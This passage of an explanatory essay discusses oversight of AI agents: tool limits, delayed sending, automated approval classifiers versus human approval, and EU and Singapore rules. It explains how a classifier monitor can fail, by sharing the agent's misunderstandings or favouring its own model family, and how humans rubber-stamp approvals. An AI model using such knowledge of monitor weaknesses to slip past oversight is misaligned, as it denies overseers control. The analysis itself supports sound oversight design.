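For the office assistant, the mail function could accept only company addresses and at most ten recipients an hour, and the calendar function could move entries but not delete them. These limits would block a mass email to clients even if no one noticed the attempt. They would also block some legitimate work, and they wouldn't stop the assistant from telling four colleagues about the wrong meeting. A sandbox can't prevent that mistake either, because an email has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

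### Delayed sending and undo

Delayed sending is a longer version of "undo send". The harness holds an email for, say, 30 minutes, then sends it unless someone has canceled it. During the delay, the harness can check the facts again and cancel the emails automatically if, for example, the user has moved the meeting back to Thursday. But if nobody notices a mistake, the delay only makes the wrong email arrive later.

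For a large mailing, the harness could send the message to five clients and hold the other 195 copies until the next morning. A confused reply might reveal a mistake before the rest go out. This wouldn't work for an urgent message, or for one that leaks confidential information to the first five.

Undo can restore a calendar entry, but no mail service can make Chloe forget a message she has read. Some services can delete an unread message from a colleague's inbox, but deleting it after she has read it doesn't remove copies she has forwarded. The assistant can send a correction, but that can't be undone either, and she may read the two messages in the wrong order. A correction also doesn't help if the first message contained a secret.

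### The dispute over automated approval

The main argument for software is that its attention doesn't fade over a long session, as people's appeared to in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic was testing its own product, so the size of the classifier's advantage is doubtful, but other experiments have also found that people approve many harmful actions. A fair comparison has to test the classifier against the person who would actually answer the prompt, who may be tired or in a hurry.

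A software reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 200 of 10,000 actions wrong. If the reviewer misses 17% of them, 34 go ahead. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, all 100 of those go ahead, plus 17 of the other 100. Language models may also favour work that resembles their own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) acknowledges this possible bias in part of its analysis, where Claude models classified reviews written by models of the same family.

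Designers can reduce this risk by using a model from another company, withholding the agent's explanations, or using ordinary code where a rule is precise enough. By default, Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's weaknesses even when the two are different versions. Human reviewers can also inherit the agent's mistakes if they rely on its summary, as participants may have done when they saw green check marks beside its claims.

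Another objection is that only the user knows certain things, such as which Thursday meeting they meant or that a change is still confidential. Software can partly solve this by recognising when to ask. It can easily detect that there are two meetings on Thursday and ask which one the user meant. But it can't detect that a change is confidential if nobody has mentioned it, and an approval prompt would help in that case only if it reminded the user.

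The last major objection is that a person who approves an action can explain the decision and answer for it, while a classifier can't. But someone who clicks "approve" by reflex is responsible in name only, and the click can let a company blame a user who had little chance of spotting the problem. Automated approval moves more of the responsibility to the people who choose the classifier, set its limits and decide which errors are acceptable. This is fairer only if they keep records, publish error rates and give people a way to challenge bad outcomes. Otherwise, it may be harder to find anyone who will answer for a mistake.

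### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context, and how autonomous the system is.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, although two people must generally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. A company could therefore probably use a classifier for routine checks. But it couldn't leave all oversight to the classifier, because organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

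These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a law in force since 27 July had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An assistant that only moves meetings probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would.

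Guidance for agents in general is less binding. Researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that people can't approve each action in long tasks. They recommended combining approval at defined points, live monitoring, review in batches and help from AI, with closer oversight for risky or irreversible actions. Developers could relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The group also warned that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

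Under Singapore's governance framework for agents, organisations should define where a person must approve, and the framework lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. By that standard, the assistant should ask before emailing the four attendees but could move the calendar entry without asking, unless the user had told it not to.
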